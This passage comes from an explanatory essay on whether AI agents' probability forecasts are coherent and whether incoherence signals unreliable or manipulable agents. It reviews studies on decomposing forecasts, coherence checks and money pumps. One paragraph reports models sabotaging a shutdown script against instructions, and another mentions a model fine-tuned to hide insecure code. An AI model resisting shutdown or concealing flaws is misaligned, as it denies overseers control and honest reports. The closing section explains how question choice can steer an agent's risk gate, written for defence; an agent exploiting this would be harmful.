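- The backup fails with probability 0.1.
- If the backup fails, an outage has a probability of 0.9.
- If the backup works, an outage has a probability of 0.1.

The law of total probability gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the operator replaces the 0.20 with 0.18, the forecasts satisfy the law exactly for this split, but they would do so even if the agent had guessed all three parts at random. Replacing the 0.20 also removes the evidence that the original forecasts were inconsistent, so an operator who wants to preserve the check has to keep both numbers.

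Splitting the forecast differently can give a different answer. Suppose the agent also estimates that half of all nights are busy, and that migrating causes an outage with probability 0.4 on a busy night and 0.1 on a quiet one. Together, these estimates give an outage probability of 0.25. The two computed forecasts, 0.18 and 0.25, are further from each other than either is from the direct forecast of 0.20.

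The replacement can even widen a contradiction elsewhere. In the original example, the agent gave a probability of 0.25 for migrating and having an outage, but its other answers implied 0.14. Replacing 0.20 with 0.18 lowers the implied probability to 0.126, which is further from 0.25.

To make all the forecasts coherent, the operator has to compute them from a single joint distribution. For the migration and the outage alone, three probabilities are enough: P(A), P(O | A) and P(O | not A). Adding the backup and the kind of night makes four yes-or-no facts, which require 15 probabilities, and ten facts require 1,023. The operator can ask for fewer probabilities by assuming that some facts are independent, but those assumptions may be false.

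When an agent forecasts the outcome of an action, it can use ordinary frequencies as weights only for facts that the action can't change, as with the back-door formula. For example, a migration puts extra load on the backup, so the agent might expect the backup to fail on 2% of ordinary nights and 10% of nights with a migration. Using the ordinary 2% would put the risk of migrating at 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116, when using the 10% gives 0.18.

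### When does computing reduce the error?

Write p for the probability of the case (here, that the backup fails), and c1 and c0 for the probability of an outage with and without it. The computed forecast is p × c1 + (1 − p) × c0. If the three parts have small errors e, e1 and e0, the error in the result is approximately

(c1 − c0) × e + p × e1 + (1 − p) × e0.

An error in p matters more when the gap between c1 and c0 is large, because it moves weight from one to the other. Now suppose that the three errors are independent, average zero, and have the same variance as the error in a direct forecast. Variances of independent errors add up once each multiplier is squared, so computing the forecast multiplies the error variance by

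(c1 − c0)² + p² + (1 − p)².

Computing reduces the error if this number is below 1. Here are two cases, assuming that a direct forecast typically misses by five percentage points:

| Case | p | Gap between c1 and c0 | Error variance multiplied by | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, makes little difference | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 3.7 points |
| Rare, nearly decides the outcome | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.46 | 6.0 points |

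The failing backup is a rare, decisive case. On these assumptions, the computed forecast of 0.18 is likely to be less accurate than the direct forecast of 0.20.

By the same formula, computing helps only if the squared gap is less than 2p(1 − p), so the gap must be below 0.71 when p is 0.5 and below 0.42 when p is 0.1. This is a problem for risk forecasts, because the cases people most want to consider separately are often rare and disastrous.

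When computing a forecast from its parts helps, it does so by averaging. If the case makes no difference and p is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5, the same as for averaging two independent answers to one question. Averaging three direct answers would do better, at 0.33, with no more questions. But a model's repeated answers are often identical, so coherence improved only modestly when Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five of them. Questions about different parts may at least produce different mistakes.

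Breaking a forecast into parts won't remove a mistake that the parts share. If the agent underestimates the risk by five percentage points both with and without a working backup, the forecast computed from those two estimates is also five points too low, whatever the probability that the backup works.

However, some parts may be easier to forecast than the whole. If the operator can take the 10% failure rate from reliable maintenance records, the error in p disappears and the multiplier falls from 1.46 to 0.82. The operator can also average the direct and computed forecasts. If their errors are independent, the average has a multiplier of (1 + 1.46) / 4, or about 0.62, which is lower than that of either forecast alone.

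### Are computed forecasts closer to the truth?

Potash could check this, because each of his invented problems has a known correct probability. The table compares each model's direct answers with the answers recomputed from its own forecasts of the parts. Errors are in log-odds, and the last column covers only the cases where the two answers differed by more than 0.5:

| Model | Error of direct answer | Error of recomputed answer | Recomputed answer closer | Recomputed answer closer when the two clashed |
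|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% | Too few cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% | Too few cases |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% | 38% of 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% | 50% of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% | 64% of 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% | 50% of 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% | 28% of 32 |

The recomputed answer beat the direct one less than half the time for every model. Many of these comparisons were near-ties, so the cases where the two answers clashed are more informative. In those cases, the recomputed answer was usually better for Gemini, and the direct answer was usually better for Haiku. An operator therefore can't use the same rule for every model when deciding which answer to trust, and even the rules for individual models are based on a few dozen cases.

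DeepSeek's clashes came mostly from errors in the weights, which are its probabilities for the hidden fact. On the items with clashes, the weights were off by an average of 1.06 in log-odds, compared with 0.63 for its conditional forecasts. Under the formula, errors in the weights matter most when the gap is large.

When the problems used words instead of numbers, the weights, conditional forecasts and direct answers had similar errors, between 0.63 and 0.69. The formula assumes roughly this, but recomputing the answer from its parts didn't reduce the error, which averaged 0.72. The errors probably weren't independent. A model that takes "usually" to mean 95% when the hidden figure is 80% can repeat that mistake in every part.

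The same split can also help one system and harm another. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested Jev and Laya, two systems that classify short texts and give a probability for every option. In one task, the systems chose among 150 labels for users' requests. Joy compared the labels they chose directly with labels computed from their probabilities for ten broad categories and for the labels within each category. Splitting the choice this way lowered Jev's accuracy from 91% to 68% and raised Laya's from 23% to 44%. It also lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on two other sets of texts.

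One of Jev's failures shows how splitting a forecast can go wrong. Asked directly about a request for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1. But the dataset files that label under banking, and Jev put the request under utilities and gave banking a probability of 0. Multiplying by 0 eliminated the correct answer, and the computed choice was "calculator". Jev had interpreted the request correctly but didn't follow the dataset's categories. Laya was poor at choosing among 150 labels, so the shorter lists may have helped, although the wording and order of the options also changed.

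Joy also tried picking the most probable category and ignoring the rest. For every combination of system and dataset, this was less accurate than summing over all the categories. An operator would make the same mistake by assuming the backup will work because it probably will, and so reporting an outage risk of 0.10 instead of 0.18.

The most favourable evidence for computing a forecast from its parts comes from opinion questions. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) repeatedly divided a population into smaller groups, asked models for an estimate about each group, and combined the estimates. The combined estimates often matched data from real people better than the models' direct estimates for the whole population. Wolf and colleagues call this the "macro fallacy", and conclude that models contain information about subgroups that their direct estimates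 don't reliably reflect.

Judging by the error formula, this method might work well for populations. Errors can cancel out across many small groups, and a census can supply the size of each group, so the weights needn't add much error. An agent forecasting an outage has no comparable source for weighting the different ways a migration can go wrong.

### Asking related questions together

Asking several questions in one prompt can reduce incoherence without any calculation by the operator. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 stock-return events in one prompt, the incoherence nearly disappeared. Asking about an event together with only its opposite also helped.

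When neither event in a pair contained the other and the two weren't opposites, the forecasts were less coherent if the model answered both questions together than if it answered each alone. Asking questions together seems to help only if it makes a contradiction easy to see. An answer of 0.3 for an outage implies 0.7 for no outage, but it constrains the probability of a network fault much less. The questions in Filbry and colleagues' single conversations, where most contradictions disappeared, were also closely related.

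An operator who tries this with the database agent should therefore put P(A), P(O | A), P(O | not A) and P(O) in the same prompt. The agent can then notice that its overall forecast of 0.30 doesn't lie between its conditional forecasts of 0.05 and 0.2.

The agent still has to decide which number to change. It could lower the 0.30 to 0.155, or it could keep the 0.30 and raise the risk of waiting from 0.05 to about 0.53, since 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.53 is also about 0.30. Both repairs are coherent, but the first leaves waiting as the safer choice, while the second makes migrating look much safer. The operator should also ask the questions separately to see which numbers moved.

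### Telling a model how to forecast

Instructions are the easiest method to use, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B to count how many past returns fell in each range, start from those proportions, and then adjust them using its judgment. This greatly increased incoherence, although giving the model a table of the same counts had reduced it. A likely explanation is that the table gave every session the same starting point, while the instruction left each session to count and adjust on its own.

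Breaking a forecast into parts didn't improve accuracy either. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 added instructions on 100 forecasting questions, using four models from 2024. An instruction to decompose the event worsened the average Brier score by 0.007, which could easily be chance. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.03, which was clearly more than chance.

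The Bayesian instruction also made the forecasts more extreme: they averaged 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain question. The models tested were not reasoning models, so newer ones may carry out a procedure better. But when Schoenegger and colleagues included OpenAI's early reasoning models in a second study, they again found no instruction that reliably helped.

Models have done better when given more information. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an agent write three to five informative subquestions for each of 500 questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before answering the main question. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

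Splitting the question may not have caused the improvement, because the subquestions also brought extra research, most of it done two days later. The improvement came from better calibration. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, which is the ability an agent needs when it compares two actions. Gemini also wrote the final forecast freely instead of computing it from the answers to the subquestions, so the forecast wasn't guaranteed to agree with them.

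In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a looser kind of structure. At each step of its research, a forecasting agent updated a note containing its current probability, the evidence on each side and any open questions. Murphy scored the forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. The note raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.3. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which may be due to chance.

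The note seems to have made the Gemini models' forecasts vary less between runs. On questions from prediction markets, where most of the improvement occurred, forecasts from separate runs typically differed from their average by about ten percentage points without the note and three with it.

Murphy also tried replacing the agent's own updates with a calculation based on Bayes' theorem. After each search, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical they would be if it weren't. Murphy used the ratio of the two ratings to update the odds. For example, ratings of 8 and 4 would roughly double them. Murphy shrank the updates because successive searches often return overlapping news, and applying the full ratio each time would count the same evidence repeatedly.

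The agent's own updates were still considerably better, with a Brier score of about 0.088 on 80 questions, compared with 0.117 for the best version of the calculation and 0.136 for the starting forecasts without any research. The comparison favoured the calculation, because Murphy had chosen the amount of shrinkage using the same 80 questions.

Adding up evidence piece by piece can miss what the pieces imply together, as one forecast about the website WorldAtlas shows. The question was whether the site would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. After finding the US government's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico, the agent kept its forecast at 65% through several inconclusive searches. When it submitted its answer, it lowered the forecast to 28% by combining two things it had already seen. The site's page looked old, and its maps were fixed images that somebody would have to redraw.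 The site did not make the change in time.

A perfectly coherent forecaster would have drawn that conclusion as soon as it saw the evidence. An imperfect one can improve by changing its mind late, which a rule that allows changes only after new evidence would forbid. (In four other runs on the same question, the agent missed the point.)

### The same problem in people

Psychologists have long known that splitting a question changes people's answers. In their support theory, published in 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. If so, people will tend to give "an outage" a lower probability than "an outage caused by a disk fault, a network fault, a configuration error or anything else", though the two are the same event, which is called the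 *unpacking* effect.

Support theory also predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, while their separate probabilities for three or more alternatives add up to more than 1. An analyst who splits a forecast into many cases could therefore give them weights that total 1.3.

Language models fit this pattern only partly. The positive sums that Zhu and Griffiths found resemble unpacking, but o1-mini often failed the check on an event and its opposite, which support theory says people should pass. In Potash's experiment, the newer models' weights added up to almost exactly 1, even with three alternatives. An operator should still check the total, since this takes no extra questions.

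Unpacking a forecast doesn't show whether the detailed answer is better. People may have forgotten some causes when they gave the short answer, or the list may have made unlikely causes seem important. In their 1993 study *Divide and Conquer?*, Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin tested decomposition directly and found that it improved neither the accuracy nor the calibration of people's estimates. Potash's result for models is similar.

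### Choosing what to split on

Someone also has to choose the parts, and models are poor at predicting which ones will matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a subquestion on which a model's separate forecasts disagree and which could change the conclusion. The researchers asked models to predict the cruxes of 59 basketball games and 15 real-world events, then compared many finished forecasts to find the actual ones. The predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than they would have if shuffled at random.

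Before one game, for instance, a model named free-throw performance as a possible crux, but its forecasts differed over facts such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The model had read all the scouting reports used in the forecasts, so missing information doesn't explain the mismatch.

An operator can find cruxes by running a forecast several times and looking for disagreements, but a short list may miss some. Nine forecasts of a basketball game typically produced 28 distinct cruxes, and the number was still rising. Comparing forecasts also can't reveal a mistake they all share. If every copy of the database agent assumes that the backup works, the backup won't appear as a crux.

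When a forecast is split on a crux, the gap between c1 and c0 is large, because a crux is a question whose answer changes the forecast a lot. By the error formula, computing the forecast from uncertain parts is most likely to make it less accurate when that gap is large.

Cruxes are more useful for deciding what to investigate. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that breaking up factual questions doesn't supply missing knowledge but can help show when an answer is unreliable. The database agent could test the backup before migrating. If its three forecasts about the backup are right, an overall forecast of 0.18 has an expected Brier score of 0.148. After the test, the forecast would be either 0.9 or 0.1, with an expected score of 0.09, and the agent would know to postpone the migration if the backup had failed.

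## Does incoherence reveal poorly grounded forecasts?

An operator who finds that an agent has contradicted itself would like to know whether its forecasts are *poorly grounded*, meaning that they don't track how the world responds to the agent's actions. If more coherent models tend to be more accurate, coherence could help someone choose a model. But an operator deciding whether to trust an agent's outage forecast for tonight needs to know whether that agent's incoherent answers tend to be its inaccurate ones, and comparing models can't show that.

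Both findings hold in experiments on general forecasts, although simple arithmetic explains part of the second. The bigger problem is that coherence checks miss errors, because the best models now make nearly all of theirs without contradicting themselves much. Nobody appears to have tested either finding on agents' forecasts about their own actions.

### Are more coherent models more accurate?

Usually they are. Paleka and colleagues compared the inconsistency of forecasters built on eight language models, most of them from 2024, with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate:

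| Check | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional** | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| **Double conditional** | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| **Expected evidence** | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

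The conditional check, which tests the product rule, did best. The expected evidence check tests the law of total probability, which matters most for comparing actions, and it did badly. (On the prediction-site questions its correlation rises to 0.77 under the frequentist metric, so the result depends heavily on how one measures a violation.)

General ability explains part of the pattern, since a stronger model tends to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a standard exam of academic knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. All ten coherence checks together correlated only slightly more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did. The conditional check correlated much more strongly, but it was the highest of ten correlations and there were few forecasters, so its result is probably partly due to luck.

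Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. But a large difference in coherence may go with a small difference in accuracy. A bettor could guarantee about 100 times as much against the least coherent model as against the most coherent one, yet all the Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, the data clearly separated 101 by coherence and only 32 by accuracy, so coherence can rank models before accuracy can.

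Measuring coherence and accuracy on the same forecasts can exaggerate the link between them. Perfectly accurate forecasts are always coherent, so a random slip in one answer tends to worsen both scores. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, avoided this problem in a study of 268 people, from poker novices to experts. Participants estimated how often three cards dealt from a deck would fit a description, such as all having the same suit. Each set of three descriptions covered every possibility exactly once, so the three estimates should have added up to 100%.

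For each level of expertise, the researchers then calculated 30 correlations between coherence on one set and accuracy on a different set. Of these, 25 were significantly positive for novices, 16 for amateurs and 27 for experts, and none was significantly negative. Earlier studies of doctors and economists had found no such link, but Zhu and colleagues calculate that the link would have been too weak to detect in some of those studies. They explain it with the Bayesian Sampler theory, in which someone who imagines more cases becomes both more accurate and more coherent. If that theory is right, coherence is a sign of careful estimation, and forcing an agent's numbers to agree wouldn't by itself make them better.

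The link is still useful for combining forecasts. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked people extra related questions, used the answers to adjust each person's forecasts, and gave more weight to the more coherent people. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average, although that figure includes the gain from the adjustment. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting also helped with nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. An operator who asks several models about the same migration could weight their forecasts this way without waiting for any outages.

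### Do contradictions mark a model's bad answers?

Within each of his seven models, Potash compared the residual (the gap between the direct and recomputed forecasts) with the direct forecast's error against the known correct probability. He called an answer coherent if the residual was at most 0.1 in log-odds and incoherent if it was above 0.5. The last column is calculated from his averages:

| Model | Rank correlation of residual and error | Average error, coherent answers | Average error, incoherent answers | Incoherent answers out of 130 | Their share of the model's total error |
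|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 | 44% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 | 44% |

In every model, incoherent answers had larger errors than coherent ones, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.8. If the correct probability is 50%, a typical error for Grok would be to answer 56% when it is coherent and 76% when it is incoherent.

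Part of this has to be true. The database agent gave 0.30 for an outage, while its other answers implied 0.155. These are 14.5 percentage points apart, so wherever the true probability lies, the two errors add up to at least 14.5 points, and at least one of them is 7 points or more. In log-odds, the same argument gives

|residual| ≤ |error of direct forecast| + |error of recomputed forecast|.

A large residual therefore means there is a large error somewhere, whatever caused the contradiction. It makes a large error in the direct forecast more likely, though the error may lie elsewhere. If the two errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct forecast's error is about 0.37, even if nothing else connects them. Potash's correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 are higher, but not by much.

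Differences in difficulty could account for much of the rest. Averaged over the models, direct forecasts missed by 0.09 when a problem stated every number and by 0.69 when it used words such as "usually". Residuals were mostly larger on the worded problems too. Mixing easy and hard problems produces a correlation even if larger residuals don't go with larger errors among equally hard problems. An operator comparing a migration tonight with one tomorrow is asking two equally hard questions, so the residual may be less informative there than Potash's figures suggest.

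The top two rows of the table show a more basic limit, which is that coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was 0.34, not far below GLM's 0.41, but only two of its 130 answers were incoherent, and those two accounted for 3% of its total error. Lowering the threshold to flag every residual above 0.1 would catch 36 of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, which account for about 47% of its error, and 39 of Claude Opus 5.5's, which account for about 56%. An operator would then have to investigate more than a quarter of all answers to find roughly half of the error.

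### Which number is wrong?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and of winning by at least 5% at 0.50. Anyone who wins by 5% also wins by 1%, so at least one number is wrong. Moving both to 0.45 makes them coherent. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

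They also tested this kind of repair on real questions, using forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. Replacing each group of forecasts with the nearest consistent group improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts also made them fully consistent, but worsened the Brier score by 4.0%. An agent told to remove its contradictions may therefore become less accurate while removing the contradictions that would have served as a warning.

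Potash's models also differed in which of two conflicting forecasts was usually worse. An operator is therefore safer doubting both until outside evidence, such as a test of the backup, settles the question.

The size of a contradiction doesn't carry over from one system to another either. Joy measured how far two text classifiers' direct answers disagreed with answers computed through broader categories, on a scale from 0 to 1:

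| System and dataset | Average disagreement when the direct answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, types of question | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| Jev, requests with 150 labels | 0.272 | 0.374 |
| Jev, requests with 60 labels | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| Laya, types of question | 0.292 | 0.498 |
| Laya, requests with 150 labels | 0.496 | 0.619 |
| Laya, requests with 60 labels | 0.464 | 0.606 |

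Wrong answers came with more disagreement than correct ones in five of the six rows. But with 150 labels, Laya's correct answers showed more disagreement than Jev's wrong ones. A disagreement threshold that suited Jev would flag far too many of Laya's correct answers, so an operator has to set the threshold separately for each agent, using some tasks with known outcomes.

### Errors that coherence checks miss

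As noted earlier, a forecaster that always says 50% passes several of the standard checks. With hardly any more effort, an agent can be fully coherent. Suppose it gives 0.5 for migrating, 0.5 for an outage with or without a migration, 0.5 for an outage overall, and 0.25 for both a migration and an outage. These five answers are coherent but contain no information about the server. An operator could detect this by asking about an action with an obvious effect, such as switching the database off. If the outage forecast stays at 0.5, the agent isn't taking the action's effect into account.

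People give uninformative answers too. Karvetski and colleagues describe how their extra questions can correct for the "fifty–fifty blip", which appears when forecasters say 0.5 to mean that they don't know.

Confident errors are more dangerous, and an agent's forecasts about its own work are especially prone to them. Coding agents overestimate their chances of success, and an agent that misjudges its own skill can make errors in the same direction in all its answers. If it expects every one of its migrations to go well, its forecasts may agree with each other *because* they share the mistake.

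### Contradictions with innocent causes

Rounding alone can make coherent estimates of small risks contradict each other. Suppose half of all nights are busy, and an agent estimates the risk of an outage at 1.6% on busy nights and 0.6% on quiet ones, which makes 1.1% overall. Rounded to whole percentages, its answers are 2%, 1% and 1%. The first two average 1.5% rather than 1%, so the residual is 0.41, close to Potash's threshold for an incoherent answer.

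In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) discuss two other innocent explanations for incoherence, ambiguity and indifference. Their example of ambiguity is an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Other researchers later found that the sabotage largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Similarly, a database agent might take "outage" to mean any dropped connection in one session and an hour offline in another, so its two forecasts would differ even though both could be right.

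A model that is indifferent between options can appear to prefer one when it has to choose. In another experiment that Graham and colleagues describe, models chose which country's citizens to save, and their choices seemed to reveal preferences between nations. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. An agent that doesn't mind whether it migrates tonight or tomorrow might likewise give an act probability of 0.7 in one session and 0.3 in another. That would violate the laws of probability without casting doubt on its outage forecasts.

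Some incoherence is noise from how the questions are worded. For GLM, only about 4% of the variation in the residuals persisted when Potash reworded the questions, compared with 44% for DeepSeek. A single large residual from GLM is therefore poor evidence that the model holds contradictory views. Yet GLM's incoherent answers had four times the error of its coherent ones. If a forecast jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 when someone rephrases the question, at least one of those answers is wrong by 15 points or more. Incoherence caused by noise is therefore still a useful warning for someone about to act on a single answer.

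### Models that training has damaged

The clearest case of contradictions revealing a fault comes from *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose questions that left little room for ambiguity or indifference, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another language model then grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

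The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic hardly ever contradicted themselves. Their answers averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Other narrowly fine-tuned models fell between these two averages.

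Most of the fine-tuned models scored no lower than before on a set of school maths problems but still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models did, so an ordinary test of ability would not have detected some of the damage. The insecure-code model was an exception. Its maths score fell from 94% to 78%, so it may simply have become less capable. For models trained on politically slanted answers to economics questions, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored normal coherence, but this doesn't show that the slant had gone, since a slanted model can be consistent.

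These answers were in words, not probabilities, and Graham and colleagues didn't score them for accuracy. But a model can't have five identities, so most of its answers about itself must be false. A company that fine-tunes its database agent on a narrow set of migration logs could ask the same questions before and after training. A sharp rise in contradictions would be a reason to distrust the new version's forecasts, even if its migrations still looked competent.

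### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question is a simpler check that also needs no known outcomes. If two runs of an agent put the risk of an outage at 0.2 and 0.4, at least one is off by at least ten percentage points, by the same arithmetic as before. The operator doesn't have to write related questions or check that they match.

Repeating a question reveals an agent's errors only if those errors vary. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers exactly, so repetition would have revealed few of its contradictions. The GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search varied more. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten of its runs improved its Brier score by 6.6%, more than moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values did. The probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to 1, and averaging also reduced violations of this rule by 42%. Purely random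 violations would have fallen by at least two-thirds. Much of the inconsistency therefore persisted across runs, and only related questions could have revealed it.

Neither method detects a consistent error shared by all the answers, and a badly chosen measure of variation can even favor a model that makes such an error. Graham and colleagues criticize a published measure that divides the variation in a model's answers by its total error. On a question with three options, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.0, the maximum for incoherence. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125, so an operator using this measure to choose between two such agents would pick the one that is usually wrong.

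## Does incoherence reveal that an agent can be manipulated?

An agent is *manipulable* if wording, framing or content that isn't evidence about the outcome can change its forecasts or choices. Incoherence reveals some ways to manipulate an agent. A trader can profit from its inconsistent prices, and someone who chooses which question to ask it can sometimes determine which action it takes. Incoherence is much weaker evidence that irrelevant remarks will sway the agent. Coherence gives no protection against a careful liar, whose story can change every forecast without causing a contradiction.

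### Must a language model be exploitable?

Goldstein makes the boldest claim about betting in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He argues that a system that works by predicting the next word must be incoherent, however large it is, and that a bettor can therefore always exploit it.

Suppose a disk fault and a network fault can't both happen tonight. A model is unsure how likely each one is, and divides its confidence among three views:

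| | Weight | Disk fault | Network fault | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third view | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Most probable answer** | | **30%** | **40%** | **30%** |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent, but the model writes whichever answer is most probable as text. For the disk and network faults, those are the first view's answers, 30% and 40%. For "either fault", the second and third views both give 30%, and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds the first view's 0.4. If each ticket pays $100, a bettor can sell the model a disk-fault ticket for $30 and a network-fault ticket for $40, buy an "either" ticket from it for $30, and gain $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts would average the views, and the averages would add up correctly. Models often choose words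 at random in proportion to the words' probabilities, which Goldstein says makes the problem worse.

The argument only works if the model is still uncertain which of several numbers to write when it gives its answer. A model that reasons first could work out the average and then be nearly certain what to write. Goldstein considers a similar objection and replies that training discourages such certainty. But GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, so it was rarely uncertain, and most of its remaining incoherence must have another cause. The claim that models are "bound to be incoherent" therefore looks too strong.

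The profits may also be too small to matter. A trading fee of a quarter of a cent per dollar staked would eliminate the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B. A company has reason to worry about this if its agent buys, sells or bids and uses one of the less coherent models.

### Trading in circles

Goldstein makes a parallel argument about preferences. Suppose an agent prefers migrating tonight to migrating tomorrow, tomorrow to the weekend, and the weekend to tonight. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* how a trader can exploit such a cycle, using a series of trades called a *money pump*. The agent starts with a plan to migrate tonight. It swaps tonight for the weekend, swaps the weekend for tomorrow, and then pays a small fee to swap tomorrow for tonight. It now has its original plan and less money, and the trader can start again.

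A model can end up with a cycle even if every ranking it considers is sensible. In Goldstein's example, the model gives the ranking "tonight, tomorrow, weekend" a weight of 0.4 and three other rankings 0.2 each. Tonight then beats tomorrow, tomorrow beats the weekend, and the weekend beats tonight, each by 0.6 to 0.4.

An agent that looks ahead can refuse the first swap, though Gustafsson argues that other versions of the money pump work even against agents with foresight. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the classic theorem about rational preferences doesn't mention exploitation. Whether an agent loses money depends on which trades it would accept.

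Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built both kinds of trap for language models. According to Andrews, they found that they could directly exploit the models' incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences. Cycles may not be common, however. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally had no cycles, and that the exceptions were all versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. People would normally build agents on those versions, although these particular models are now old.

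One reply to Goldstein is that the agent is the single conversation, not the underlying model. A model with its earlier answers of 30% and 40% in context can add them to get 70% for "either fault". Goldstein accepts that coherence within a conversation is possible in principle, which fits the results in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

The reply protects a company only if a trader has to stay in one conversation. An agent that starts a new session for every email can sell a ticket in one session and buy it back at a higher price in the next. Even within one conversation, whoever chooses the order of the questions can influence the answers, as the Taiwan example showed.

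### Whoever picks the question

Suppose the company lets the agent migrate the database only if the agent puts the risk of an outage below 0.19. The agent says 0.20 when asked directly, but the risk computed from its answers about the backup is 0.18. An engineer can therefore get the migration allowed or blocked by choosing which questions to ask, without lying or placing a bet.

This contradiction is tiny, since betting on 0.20 and 0.18 as two prices for the same event guarantees a profit of only 0.01 per unit staked. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.60 guarantee ten times as much, but nobody could use them to start a migration because both are above the limit. An operator worried about manipulation should therefore check whether an agent's forecasts for the same event fall on both sides of the limit, which an overall incoherence score doesn't show.

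The operator could also fix a set of questions in advance and use the highest risk the agent forecasts in its answers. Someone who added another wording could then block a migration but not cause one to go ahead. Wrongly blocking an action is usually safer than wrongly allowing it, unless the action is an urgent security update.

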